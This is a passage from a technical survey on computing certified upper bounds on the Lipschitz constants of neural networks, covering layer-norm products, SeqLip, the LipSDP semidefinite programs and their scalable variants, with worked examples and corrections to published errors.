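Combettes and Pesquet prove that this maximum never exceeds their averaged bound. On their random networks, it averaged 45% of the product. They also call the norm of the linear map, ‖W_K … W₁‖, a lower bound. It is a lower bound on these estimates, but it can exceed the true Lipschitz constant, as it does here at 4.47.

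If all weights are non-negative, no search is necessary, because the maximum is the norm of the linear map with all units active. Some input activates all relevant units at once, so this norm is the exact Lipschitz constant over the whole input space. For other networks, replacing every weight with its absolute value and computing the norm of the resulting linear map gives a bound. This bound is 4.47 in the example, but it ignores cancellation between weights and can be far worse than the product of the layer norms when layers are wide.

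For deeper networks, the search has to cover the units of all hidden layers together. SeqLip, the method of Scaman and Virmaux, splits it into one search per hidden layer. A singular value decomposition writes the middle matrix of a three-matrix network as W₂ = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations (or reflections) and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values. SeqLip takes the square root of Σ and gives one copy to each neighbour:

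‖W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁‖ ≤ ‖W₃D₂U√Σ‖ · ‖√ΣVᵀD₁W₁‖

Each factor now contains only one set of slopes, so a network with two hidden layers of 20 units requires checking about 2 million cases instead of 10¹². The resulting bound never exceeds the product of the layer norms, but splitting the norm loses some accuracy.

SeqLip gives a certified bound only if it checks every case, which Scaman and Virmaux do for layers of up to 20 units. For larger layers they use gradient ascent, which can stop at a local maximum. For the function 3 relu(x) − 2 relu(x − 1), a search that starts with only the second unit active finds a slope of size 2. Activating the first unit reduces this to 1, so the search stops, although the true constant is 3. For very large layers they also keep only the 200 largest singular values, which can lower the result further. On networks small enough to check, gradient ascent was at most 1%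 too low. The outputs for larger networks are therefore plausible estimates but cannot certify a radius.

### The choice of norm and the scale of the weights

The product argument works for any norm if each matrix is measured by the most it can stretch a vector in that norm. For the maximum norm, this is the largest sum of absolute values in any row, and for the 1-norm (the sum of absolute values), it is the largest sum of absolute values in any column. The table gives the results for the example network.

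| Norm | ‖W₁‖ | ‖W₂‖ | Product | Maximum over slopes | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 2.83 | 2.45 | 6.93 | 4.47 | 2.83 |
| Maximum | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Sum of absolute values | 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

Wide layers can make the product very large in the maximum norm. If a layer has 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and weights of random sign and size 0.03, the absolute values in each row sum to 30, while the spectral norm is about 1.9. For a deep network, it can be better to multiply the spectral norms and convert the result to the maximum norm once at the end. The conversion multiplies the bound by the square root of the number of network inputs, which is 28 for a 784-pixel image.

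The product also depends on how the weights are scaled. If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and divide its outgoing weights by c, the network still computes the same function. With c = √8 for the third unit of the example, ‖W₁‖ is still 2.83 but ‖W₂‖ falls from 2.45 to 1.58, so the Euclidean product falls from 6.93 to 4.47. With c = 0.1, the product rises to 56.7. The maximum over slopes is 4.47 in every case, because c cancels when the matrices are multiplied, so no rescaling can bring the product below 4.47.

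## How does semidefinite programming give a tighter bound?

The product of layer norms uses only one fact about ReLU, that it never enlarges a difference. ReLU also never reverses a difference, so if a unit's input rises, its output rises or stays the same. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, which uses both facts for every unit at once. For the example network relu(2x1 − 1) − relu(−2x1 − 1) + 2 relu(x2), LipSDP lowers the Euclidean bound from 6.93 to 4.47. This equals the maximum over slopes, and LipSDP reaches it without searching through activation patterns.

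### One quadratic inequality per unit

Take two network inputs. For some unit, let u be the difference between its two inputs and v the difference between its two outputs. For ReLU, v always lies between 0 and u, and a single inequality expresses this:

v(u − v) ≥ 0

The product is negative if v and u have opposite signs or if v is larger than u in size. The unit's bias does not appear because it cancels when we subtract one input from the other.

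For an activation whose slope lies between α and β, the inequality becomes (v − αu)(βu − v) ≥ 0. Both ReLU and tanh have α = 0 and β = 1. Fazlyab and colleagues also use β = 1 for the sigmoid, but *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gives the tight value of 1/4. Using 1 instead raises the bound by a factor of four for each hidden layer of sigmoids.

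Such inequalities come from control theory, where engineers use them to analyze feedback loops with nonlinear parts. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) states them for any finite range of slopes, including negative ones.

### From the inequalities to a bound

In a network with one hidden layer, changing the input by d changes the inputs to the hidden units by u = W₁d, their outputs by some v, and the network's output by W₂v. We want a number ρ such that ‖W₂v‖² ≤ ρ‖d‖² whenever every unit satisfies its inequality.

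LipSDP gives each of the n hidden units a multiplier λᵢ, which must not be negative, and requires that

‖W₂v‖² + 2λ₁v₁(u₁ − v₁) + … + 2λₙvₙ(uₙ − vₙ) ≤ ρ‖d‖²

for all d and v, including combinations that the network never produces. For two actual inputs, every added term is zero or positive. Removing these terms can only lower the left side, so ‖W₂v‖² ≤ ρ‖d‖² and √ρ is a certified upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

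Everything in this requirement is quadratic in d and v, so we can write it as a condition on a matrix. Let T be the diagonal matrix of the multipliers, and let a semicolon separate the two rows of blocks:

M = [ −ρI, W₁ᵀT ; TW₁, −2T + W₂ᵀW₂ ]

The requirement holds exactly when M has no positive eigenvalue. M depends linearly on ρ and the multipliers, so finding the smallest possible ρ is a semidefinite program. This is a convex optimization problem in which a matrix that is linear in the unknowns (here −M) must have no negative eigenvalue. Because the problem is convex, a solver cannot get stuck at a merely local optimum, as gradient ascent over slopes can.

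The resulting bound is never worse than the product of the layer norms, because setting every multiplier to ‖W₂‖² makes ρ = ‖W₁‖²‖W₂‖² feasible. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) also argues that a solution always exists, but proposes multipliers half as large. With those multipliers, the condition can fail for every ρ, as it does for the example network.

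Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026) point out in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* that the matrix condition is sufficient but not necessary. The true Lipschitz constant can therefore be smaller than the best √ρ.

### The example by hand

Let the input of the example network move by (d₁, d₂), and let the outputs of its three units change by a, b and c. The inputs to the units change by 2d₁, −2d₁ and d₂, and the network's output changes by a − b + 2c. With multipliers 2.5, 2.5 and 20 and ρ = 20, the requirement is

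(a − b + 2c)² + 5a(2d₁ − a) + 5b(−2d₁ − b) + 40c(d₂ − c) ≤ 20(d₁² + d₂²)

Multiplying out shows that the right side minus the left side equals

20(d₁ − (a − b)/4)² + 20(d₂ − c)² + ((a − b)/2 − 4c)² + 2.5(a + b)²

A sum of squares is never negative, so the requirement holds for all values. The certified bound is √20, or about 4.47.

No other multipliers give a smaller bound. Suppose the input moves by (2, 1) and every unit passes on its change in full, so that a = 4, b = −4 and c = 1. Then v(u − v) = 0 for every unit, so the multipliers have no effect. The output changes by 10 and the input by √5, a ratio of 4.47.

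The real network cannot change in this way, because its biases prevent the first two units from being active together. LipSDP does not use the biases. If we change the first two biases from −1 to 1, both units are active whenever x1 is between −1/2 and 1/2, and the true Lipschitz constant rises from 2.83 to 4.47. The weights are the same in both networks, so LipSDP must give the same bound for both, and that bound must be at least 4.47 to be valid for the second.

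This limitation applies to every method that uses only the weights. For any ReLU network and any activation pattern, some choice of biases produces that pattern at some input. The maximum over slopes is therefore the true constant of some network with the same weights, and no valid method that ignores the biases can return a smaller bound. For the network that copies its input through ten hidden layers, LipSDP still gives 1,024, although the true constant is 1. LipSDP's bound can also exceed the maximum over slopes. Computing that maximum is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always match it.

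### One multiplier per neuron or per layer

LipSDP-Neuron uses a separate multiplier for each hidden unit. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier for all units in a layer, so it has fewer unknowns but gives a looser bound. In the example, the best common multiplier is about 4.9, which gives ρ = 30.9 and a bound of 5.56.

| Method | Bound for the example network | Certified radius at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
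| Product of layer norms | 6.93 | 0.43 |
| Writing ReLU as half the identity | 5.70 | 0.53 |
| LipSDP-Layer | 5.56 | 0.54 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 4.47 | 0.67 |
| True constant | 2.83 | 1.06 |

Separate multipliers help because they compensate for the scale of each unit's weights. Rescaling a unit by c, which leaves the network's function unchanged, multiplies its u and v by c, and dividing its multiplier by c² cancels the effect. In the example, rescaling the third unit by c = √8 lowers its multiplier from 20 to 2.5, equal to the multipliers of the other two units, and LipSDP-Layer then also gives 4.47. LipSDP-Neuron gives the same bound however the units are scaled, so it is at least as tight as the product of the layer norms under the best scaling.

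### Several hidden layers

With more hidden layers, the output changes of one layer, multiplied by the next weight matrix, are the input changes of the next. LipSDP adds the weighted inequalities of all hidden units in the network. For two hidden layers with diagonal multiplier matrices T₁ and T₂, the matrix is

M = [ −ρI, W₁ᵀT₁, 0 ; T₁W₁, −2T₁, W₂ᵀT₂ ; 0, T₂W₂, −2T₂ + W₃ᵀW₃ ]

Again, √ρ is a certified bound if M has no positive eigenvalue. Each further layer adds a row and column of blocks to M. Because one problem covers all the layers, the bound accounts for mismatches between the directions that successive layers stretch most, which the product of norms ignores.

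The matrix has one row for every network input and every hidden unit, so a network with a 784-pixel input image and five hidden layers of 100 units needs 1,284 rows. For a deep network, most blocks of the matrix are zero because only neighbouring layers interact, and faster solvers use this sparsity.

*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP's bounds as the least conservative available with a polynomial-time guarantee. This is a comparison with other published methods, not a theorem about all polynomial-time algorithms. Higher-order relaxations from polynomial optimization can give tighter bounds but require more computation.

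### The original experiments

Fazlyab and colleagues ran LipSDP on a nine-core processor with 16 GB of memory. The table gives some of their computation times.

| Network | Hidden units | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 500 | 5.2 s | 2.9 s |
| One hidden layer | 1,000 | 27.9 s | 17.9 s |
| One hidden layer | 3,000 | 735 s | 473 s |
| 100 hidden layers of 100 units | 10,000 | 136 s | 40 s |
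| 500 hidden layers of 100 units | 50,000 | 708 s | 216 s |

For networks with one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 141 times as long with six times as many units, which is slightly less than cubic growth. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier instead of 3,000 but was only about a third faster, because its matrix is just as large. The deep networks took less time per unit because Fazlyab and colleagues split them into five-layer pieces and multiplied the pieces' bounds. The resulting bound is somewhat less accurate because it doesn't account for mismatched directions where two pieces meet.

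For MNIST classifiers with five hidden layers and more than 97% accuracy, LipSDP-Neuron gave smaller Lipschitz bounds than SeqLip and the averaged-activation method of Combettes and Pesquet, although the paper shows the values only in a plot. In another test, networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had smaller bounds than normally trained ones.

Their claim that the bounds for MNIST networks "almost coincide with the true Lipschitz constant" is less well supported. Like Combettes and Pesquet, they treat ‖W_K … W₁‖, the norm of the network with all units active, as a lower limit on the true constant, but it is a lower limit only on LipSDP's result. A close match between the two shows that LipSDP could hardly have returned a lower value for those weights, but not that the true constant is that large.

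### The error in the version that couples neurons

The 2019 paper also proposed a third version, LipSDP-Network, and described it as the most accurate. It adds an inequality for every pair of hidden units i and j:

(vᵢ − vⱼ)((uᵢ − uⱼ) − (vᵢ − vⱼ)) ≥ 0

All units use the same activation function, so for a single network input, two different units are two points on the same curve and the slope restriction applies between them. This was the reason for applying the restriction between different units. But u and v are changes between two network inputs, and how much a unit's output changes depends on where its input started, so the restriction may not hold for them.

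Pauli and colleagues disproved the inequality in 2020 with two ReLU units. The first unit's input goes from −1.5 to 0, so its output stays at zero. The second unit's input goes from 0 to 1, and so does its output. This gives u₁ − u₂ = 0.5 and v₁ − v₂ = −1, and the left side of the inequality is −1.5. (In their notation, which doubles this expression, the value should be −3. The paper prints −2, but the conclusion is the same.)

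They also give a complete network for which the method produces a false bound:

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5

This function closely follows the cosine between −π/2 and π/2, and its steepest slope has magnitude about 0.93. The inputs to its two hidden units are −x − 1 and −x + 1, which change by the same amount, so u₁ = u₂. The coupling inequality then becomes −(v₁ − v₂)² ≥ 0, which holds only if v₁ = v₂. Since the network's output changes by v₂ − v₁, the semidefinite program treats the output as constant and accepts any positive number, however small, as a Lipschitz bound.

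The published proof fails because it misapplies a lemma that requires every unit to have the same function. It applies the lemma to the function that maps a change δ in a unit's input to the change in its output, φ(z + δ) − φ(z), where φ is the activation and z is the unit's original input. This function depends on z, which generally differs between units.

LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer remain valid because each of their inequalities compares a unit only with itself, which in matrix form means T must be diagonal. Constraints that couple different units are still valid when they describe a single run of the network. For example, *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) lists coupled multipliers from other work by Fazlyab and colleagues among the valid constraints on a ReLU layer's inputs and outputs.

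Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) later used the faulty version in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, which shares three authors with the original paper. In tests on random networks, they coupled each unit with up to six units on either side. In a footnote added after publication, they acknowledge the counterexample, say that the original claim has since been amended, and concede that in general only the version without coupling certifies the Lipschitz constant. The tighter bounds obtained with coupling in those tests are therefore not certificates.

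Two other papers use the correct set but describe its history in ways that could mislead. The 2026 review by Luo and colleagues gives the diagonal form but attributes it to the erroneous lemma in the 2019 paper without mentioning the error. *ECLipsE* (2024) cites the counterexample as evidence that the other two versions are valid, although it refutes only the coupled one. *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) correctly reports that LipSDP-Network was disproved. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) explicitly chooses a diagonal T to avoid the problem.

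### Activations that sort their inputs

Some activations act on several units together. GroupSort divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values in each group, and is called MaxMin when the groups have two units. Designers of networks with small Lipschitz constants often use these activations because sorting only rearranges values and does not shrink gradients as an inactive ReLU does.

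Sorting violates the inequality for individual units. If a pair of inputs changes from (0, 1) to (3, 1), the sorted output changes from (0, 1) to (1, 3). The second output rises by 2 although the second input does not change, so v(u − v) is −4. One can rewrite MaxMin as a combination of ReLUs and a direct connection, but applying LipSDP to that form gives a bound of √2, although MaxMin's Lipschitz constant is 1.

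Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024), in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, instead use the facts that sorting a group of values never increases the Euclidean distance between two vectors and leaves the sum of the values unchanged. Each group therefore has a nonnegative multiplier for the inequality ‖u‖² ≥ ‖v‖², where u and v are the differences between the two vectors before and after sorting, and a multiplier of either sign for the equality of the sums. MaxMin sorts values in pairs, so it still has one multiplier per unit on average.

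A small network shows why the sum constraint matters. If MaxMin sorts x and −x and the output layer adds the results, the output is always zero. Both weight matrices have norm √2, so the product bound is 2, and the distance inequality alone doesn't improve it. Adding the constraint that MaxMin's inputs and outputs have equal sums lowers the bound to zero.

A similar method works for Householder activations, which reflect a group of values when it lies on one side of a plane through the origin. The activation never changes the component parallel to the plane, so the method uses that component in place of the sum.

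Pauli and colleagues tested their method on MaxMin networks that classified MNIST digits with more than 96% accuracy. They compared the bounds with the steepest gradient found among 200,000 random inputs, which is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant. In the table, the number of layers includes the output layer.

| Network | Steepest sampled gradient | Sorting constraints (time) | LipSDP with MaxMin rewritten as ReLUs | Product of layer norms |
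|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 16 units each | 21.0 | 22.6 (54 s) | 23.9 | 23.5 |
| 2 layers, 32 units each | 34.6 | 38.6 (86 s) | 40.3 | 42.5 |
| 5 layers, 64 units each | 232 | 387 (360 s) | 623 | 521 |
| 8 layers, 64 units each | 258 | 722 (116 s) | 1,684 | 1,241 |
| 8 layers, 256 units each | 207 | 642 (612 s) | – | 934 |
| 18 layers, 128 units each | 536 | 24,271 (300 s) | – | 74,167 |

For the two smallest networks, Pauli and colleagues could also check every way the groups might be sorted, including any that cannot occur. The semidefinite bound was only 2% to 3% above the maximum over all these sortings, so better multipliers could hardly have improved it.

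The semidefinite bound's advantage over the product of norms grows with depth, from 4% in the smallest network to a factor of three in the 18-layer one. Its gap to the sampled gradients grows much faster, and at 18 layers the bound is 45 times the steepest sampled gradient. Random sampling can miss steep regions, so this ratio doesn't measure how loose the bound is. Rewriting MaxMin as ReLUs gave a looser bound than multiplying the norms in all the deeper networks where the solver returned a result.

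### The maximum norm

Converting a Euclidean bound to the maximum norm often makes it looser. A semidefinite program can avoid the conversion by directly bounding the change in one output at a time, such as a class score. If dⱼ is the change in input j, then no input changes by more than 1 exactly when dⱼ² ≤ 1 for every j. These constraints are quadratic, so each can have its own multiplier alongside those for the hidden units.

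For the example network, whose true constant is 4, the direct program gives a bound of 6, while converting the Euclidean bound gives √2 · 4.47, or 6.32. As in the Euclidean case, the program's bound equals the maximum over slopes, which is above the true constant because the program allows the two opposed units to be active together.

The difference is larger for images. For the smallest MaxMin network of Pauli and colleagues, the direct bound on the score for the digit 8 was 203, compared with 633 for the converted bound and 543 for the product of maximum-norm layer norms. For the 18-layer network with 128 units per layer, the three values were about 2 × 10⁵, 7 × 10⁵ and 3 × 10¹⁶. For two networks with a single hidden layer, however, rewriting MaxMin as ReLUs gave bounds in this norm about 2% lower than the sorting constraints did.

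### Residual and convolutional networks

Semidefinite bounds can also account for cancellation in a residual block. Take the block x − relu(x), which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Adding the constants of the two terms gives 2. In LipSDP, if the input changes by d and the ReLU's output by v, a multiplier of 1 gives

(d − v)² + 2v(d − v) = d² − v² ≤ d²

so ρ = 1 and the bound is exact. Pauli and colleagues extend the matrix condition to networks with many residual blocks, and to implicit models, whose output is the solution of an equation instead of the result of a fixed sequence of layers.

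Fazlyab and colleagues suggest writing out a convolutional layer's full weight matrix and applying LipSDP unchanged, but this is rarely practical. A layer with 64 channels and a 56-by-56 image has 200,704 units, and each unit adds a row to M. The largest single matrix in the 2019 timing tests covered about 3,000 units.

Later methods describe a convolution by a small set of equations applied repeatedly across the image, as control engineers describe a system that evolves over time. The matrix condition then involves the kernel instead of the full weight matrix. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024) also treats the network one layer at a time and reports bounds significantly lower than those from methods based on spectral norms.

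## How are semidefinite bounds made to work on deep and wide networks?

Because LipSDP's matrix has a row for every network input and every hidden unit, solving the semidefinite program takes too much time and memory for large networks. Later methods break the matrix condition into smaller ones or replace it with something easier to compute. Some give the same bound as LipSDP, and others give a looser one.

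### The cost of one large matrix

Standard solvers use interior-point methods. *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* estimates that the time for each step grows at least with the cube of the number of rows, and memory at least with the square. Doubling the width of every layer therefore makes each step take at least eight times as long. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) describe computation as growing exponentially with depth, but that is too strong, since solvers handle semidefinite programs in polynomial time.

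How large a network the direct program can handle depends on the solver and the formulation. Fazlyab and colleagues solved it for one hidden layer of 3,000 units. Xue and colleagues solved it for random networks with up to 50 layers of 50 units, or about 2,450 rows, on a machine with 125 GB of memory. They found it almost always much faster to solve the dual, a companion problem with the same optimal value. However, *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* puts the practical limit at 1,400 rows for a machine with 120 GB. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests, the direct program did not finish within an hour on networks with 30 or more layers of at least 60 units. Even a small MNIST classifier with two convolutional layers has more than 5,600 rows.

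### Splitting the matrix without changing the bound

With two hidden layers, the LipSDP matrix M has zeros where the network input would meet the second hidden layer. As a result, M has no positive eigenvalue exactly when some symmetric matrix S makes the same true of two smaller matrices:

[ −ρI, W₁ᵀT₁ ; T₁W₁, −S ] and [ S − 2T₁, W₂ᵀT₂ ; T₂W₂, −2T₂ + W₃ᵀW₃ ]

One direction is easy, because adding the two matrices in their proper places gives M. The other direction is a theorem about matrices with this pattern of zeros, called chordal sparsity. Xue and colleagues use this theorem to build Chordal-LipSDP, which gives the same bound as LipSDP. For 50 layers of 50 units, it replaces the single large matrix with 49 matrices of at most 100 rows.

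But the solver now has to find S as well. S need not be diagonal, so each overlap at a layer of 50 units adds 1,275 unknowns. In the tests, Chordal-LipSDP was much faster than LipSDP on networks with more than 20 layers, but not always on those with ten or fewer. The method helps little with wide networks, because two neighbouring layers of 1,000 units still need a matrix with 2,000 rows. *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* points out that the tested networks had only two inputs and at most 50 units per layer, and that the extra constraints can cancel the gain.

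### Cutting the network into blocks

A simpler method, which Fazlyab and colleagues used for their deep networks, is to run LipSDP on blocks of consecutive layers and multiply the results. The bound is still valid but usually weaker. With single-layer blocks, it is the product of the layer norms. Longer blocks usually give tighter bounds but take more computation.

Xu and Sivaranjani split networks into blocks of ten layers, processed three at a time, and got results where the undivided semidefinite program ran out of time. Splitting between layers does not help when a single layer is too wide.

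### Passing a matrix from layer to layer

ECLipsE, published in 2024, also works through the network one layer at a time. It passes on a matrix that records how far the layer's output can move in each direction, instead of reducing each part to a single number.

Let d be the change in the network's input and v_k the resulting change in the output of hidden layer k, with v₀ = d. The method maintains a matrix P_k, with only positive eigenvalues, such that

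v_{k−1}ᵀ P_k v_{k−1} ≤ ‖d‖²

For input changes of length 1 or less, this confines the layer's output changes to an ellipsoid. The calculation starts with P₁ = I and continues with

P_{k+1} = 2T_k − T_k W_k P_k⁻¹ W_kᵀ T_k

where T_k is a diagonal matrix with one positive multiplier for each unit. (These are LipSDP's multipliers divided by ρ.) After the last hidden layer, ℓ, the squared Lipschitz bound is the largest eigenvalue of W_{ℓ+1} P_{ℓ+1}⁻¹ W_{ℓ+1}ᵀ.

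The proof that each ellipsoid is valid takes three steps:

1. By the slope restriction, v_kᵀT_k(W_k v_{k−1} − v_k) is never negative, whatever the multipliers are.
2. Let w = v_{k−1} − P_k⁻¹W_kᵀT_k v_k. Since wᵀP_k w is never negative, multiplying it out gives v_{k−1}ᵀP_k v_{k−1} ≥ 2v_kᵀT_kW_k v_{k−1} − v_kᵀT_kW_kP_k⁻¹W_kᵀT_k v_k.
3. By step 1, the first term on the right is at least 2v_kᵀT_k v_k. The right side is therefore at least v_kᵀP_{k+1}v_k, so this quantity is also at most ‖d‖².

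The bound is valid for any positive multipliers, as long as P_{k+1} has only positive eigenvalues. A poor choice of multipliers makes the ellipsoid larger and the bound looser.

Xu and Sivaranjani prove that these layer-by-layer conditions are together equivalent to LipSDP's single condition, so splitting the condition does not itself weaken the bound. The bound can still be weaker than LipSDP's because the method fixes each layer's multipliers before it reaches the later layers. Of those later layers, ECLipsE uses only the next one when it sets the multipliers. It solves a small semidefinite program for the largest c such that P_{k+1} − cW_{k+1}ᵀW_{k+1} has no negative eigenvalue. In a network with one hidden layer, the next layer is the last, so ECLipsE gives the same bound as LipSDP-Neuron, which is 4.47 for the example network relu(2x1 − 1) − relu(−2x1 − 1) + 2 relu(x2).

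ECLipsE's running time grows in proportion to network depth, but its memory use does not grow with depth. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) reports that ECLipsE's bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's in practice.

### Multipliers without a solver

ECLipsE-Fast solves no semidefinite programs. It sets the multiplier for every unit in layer k to 1/σ_k, where σ_k is the largest eigenvalue of W_k P_k⁻¹ W_kᵀ.

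In the example network, σ₁ is 8, so all three multipliers are 1/8. P₂ then has an eigenvalue of 1/8 in the direction (1, −1, 0) and 15/64 in the direction (0, 0, 1). The output weights (1, −1, 2) have components with squared lengths 2 and 4 in those directions. The squared bound is therefore 2 · 8 + 4 · 64/15 ≈ 33.07, and the bound is 5.75, compared with 6.93 for the product of layer norms. ECLipsE-Fast never gives a larger bound than the product, because every eigenvalue of P_{k+1} is at least 1/σ_k, which limits the growth of the squared bound at the next layer to a factor of ‖W_{k+1}‖².

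*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* derives other formulas for the multipliers. ECLipsE-SN uses c/σ_k, where c is any number between 0 and 2. ECLipsE-GC gives each unit its own multiplier, c divided by the sum of absolute values in that unit's row of W_k P_k⁻¹ W_kᵀ. In the example network, the row sums are 8, 8 and 1. With c = 1, the multipliers are 1/8, 1/8 and 1, which happen to be LipSDP's optimal ones, so the bound is also 4.47. ECLipsE-GCS rescales the rows and columns before adding, and ECLipsE-Shift treats the diagonal entries separately.

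The table compares the formulas on the example network and three networks from the paper, with c chosen separately for each formula and type of network.

| Formula | Example network | MNIST, 3 layers of 100 units | MNIST, 3 layers of 400 units | Random weights, 100 layers of 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLipsE-Fast | 5.75 | 18.79 | 19.92 | 74.57 |
| ECLipsE-SN | 5.57 | 17.40 | 19.04 | 74.57 |
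| ECLipsE-GC | 4.47 | 18.23 | 21.38 | 67.64 |
| ECLipsE-GCS | 4.47 | 17.71 | 19.92 | 91.33 |
| ECLipsE-Shift | 5.30 | 17.32 | 18.92 | 74.40 |

Every formula gives a valid bound and none is always the best, so one can compute them all and keep the smallest. On the paper's networks, this lowers ECLipsE-Fast's bound by 3% to about 10%. The best c also varies by network. For ECLipsE-SN, c = 1.3 improved the bounds for the MNIST networks but worsened those for the deep random networks. The paper doesn't list LipSDP's bounds for the same networks, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap to LipSDP these formulas close.

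The matrices P_k are also useful when a network controls a physical system. Reducing the network to one Lipschitz constant discards information about which directions matter to that system. Wang and colleagues instead run the recursion through all layers but the last and combine the result with the system's equations. The size of the remaining stability problem depends on the network's last two layers, not its depth.

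### Restricting the inputs

Xu and Sivaranjani adapt the recursion to a ball of inputs around a chosen point. At each layer, P_k gives a Lipschitz bound for the input to every unit. Multiplying this bound by the ball's radius gives a limit on how far the unit's input can move from its value at the centre. If a ReLU's input cannot change sign, its slope is fixed at 0 or 1. For smooth activations such as tanh, the range of possible slopes narrows. The method uses these tighter slope limits to choose the layer's multipliers before moving to the next layer.

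This uses the biases, which LipSDP ignores. In the example network, the second unit's input is −3 at (1, 1) and changes by at most 2.2 within a ball of radius 1.1 around that point, so the unit is inactive throughout the ball. Removing it lowers the bound from 4.47 to the true constant of 2.83 and raises the certified radius at (1, 1) from 0.67 to 1.06. The certified radius can't exceed the ball's radius.

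Xu and Sivaranjani compared 13 methods on 20 random ReLU networks with five inputs and 5 to 25 layers of 10 to 60 units. The ball had radius 1. With 40 units per layer and a ten-minute limit, SeqLip failed even on five-layer networks, and the averaged-activation method of Combettes and Pesquet failed at 20 layers. Xu and Sivaranjani plot each bound as a fraction of the product of layer norms. The lowest fractions came from LipSDP-Neuron, GLipSDP (another method whose running time grows linearly with depth), and the most accurate version of the new method. ECLipsE's bounds were somewhat looser. The closed-form methods gave still looser bounds but took almost no time.

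The tests on larger networks used 30 to 70 layers of 60 to 120 units, with a one-hour limit. The most accurate local version took about as long on one processor as LipSDP with ten-layer blocks took on three. In the 60-layer networks, GLipSDP failed when layers had more than 60 units. The local bound was more than 10⁷ times smaller than the one from LipSDP with blocks in one case, and more than 10⁹ times smaller in another. These ratios compare a bound for one small ball of inputs with a bound for all inputs, so they mostly reflect how flat the networks were in that ball.

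A test with shrinking balls shows the same effect. For a random network with 30 layers of 128 units, the product of layer norms was 3 × 10¹⁰, while the slope at the centre was 0.0015. The bound from the most accurate version dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25 and came close to 0.0015 for the smallest balls. The gain was much smaller for a trained MNIST classifier with three hidden layers, where the average certified radius was 6.14 times as large with local bounds as with the product of layer norms. None of these local bounds gives a global guarantee.

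### Replacing the condition with a penalty

EP-LipSDP turns LipSDP into a problem about a single eigenvalue. Suppose we know a number B such that, for input changes of length 1 or less, the squared changes of all inputs and hidden units add up to at most B. Multiplying layer norms gives such a number. Then for any ρ and any nonnegative multipliers,

L² ≤ ρ + B · max(0, largest eigenvalue of M)

This is LipSDP's bound when M has no positive eigenvalue; otherwise, the second term compensates for the violation. Gradient methods like those used to train networks can therefore improve the multipliers, using much less memory than an interior-point solver. Wang and colleagues report that the reformulation has the same optimal bound as LipSDP.

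In practice, the optimization may stop far from that optimum. LipDiff, which implements this approach with automatic differentiation, gave the loosest bounds in Xu and Sivaranjani's tests on small networks. On the large networks, its results were higher than the product of layer norms. These results are useless but still valid, because any number above a valid upper bound is also an upper bound, although Xu and Sivaranjani call them invalid.

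### Convolutional networks

Convolutional layers are usually too wide for any method that needs a matrix row for every unit. *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* cuts the network between layers into blocks and divides each block's output image into a grid of patches. Each patch depends on only part of the block's input, so LipSDP can bound it separately. On random networks, this took 55% less time on average than cutting between layers alone.

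The paper's method of combining patches does not always give an upper bound on the layer's Lipschitz constant. It adds the fourth powers of the patches' Lipschitz constants and takes the fourth root, but the proof treats pixels shared by several patches as if they were separate. For a 3-by-3 image and a 2-by-2 kernel with all weights equal to 0.5, each of the four output pixels has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the formula gives 1.41, but the layer's true constant is 1.5.

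Taking the square root of the sum of squares is always valid and gives 2 here. For a block divided into four patches, this raises the result by a factor of at most 1.41. On the paper's MNIST network, a single such block could cancel the reported improvement, because the product of layer norms, 91.3, is only 1.39 times the reported figure of 65.8. For a CIFAR-10 network with five convolutional layers, the method reduced the figure from 3.7 × 10⁸ to 1.5 × 10⁶ in about seven minutes. Much of that improvement would probably remain after the correction, but even the lower figure is far too large to certify a useful radius.

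## What do polynomial optimization and moment hierarchies add?

LipSDP and its faster variants use only a network's weights, so their bounds also cover combinations of active units that the biases rule out. Polynomial optimization can also use the biases. It expresses the Lipschitz constant as the maximum of a polynomial, then bounds that maximum with a series of increasingly tight relaxations. The computation grows so quickly as the relaxations tighten that only the loosest are practical for networks with hundreds of units.

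### From a gradient to a polynomial

In the maximum norm, the Lipschitz constant of a network with one output is the largest sum of absolute partial derivatives. Multiplying each partial derivative gⱼ by a variable tⱼ between −1 and 1, then maximizing the sum over the tⱼ, removes the absolute values. With two inputs, the largest value of t₁g₁ + t₂g₂ is |g₁| + |g₂|, which occurs when tⱼ is 1 for positive gⱼ and −1 for negative gⱼ. The tⱼ describe the direction in which the input changes.

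The partial derivatives are themselves polynomials in the slopes of the units. For the example network relu(2x1 − 1) − relu(−2x1 − 1) + 2 relu(x2), with slopes s₁, s₂ and s₃, they are 2s₁ + 2s₂ and 2s₃. The polynomial to maximize is therefore

p = 2t₁s₁ + 2t₁s₂ + 2t₂s₃
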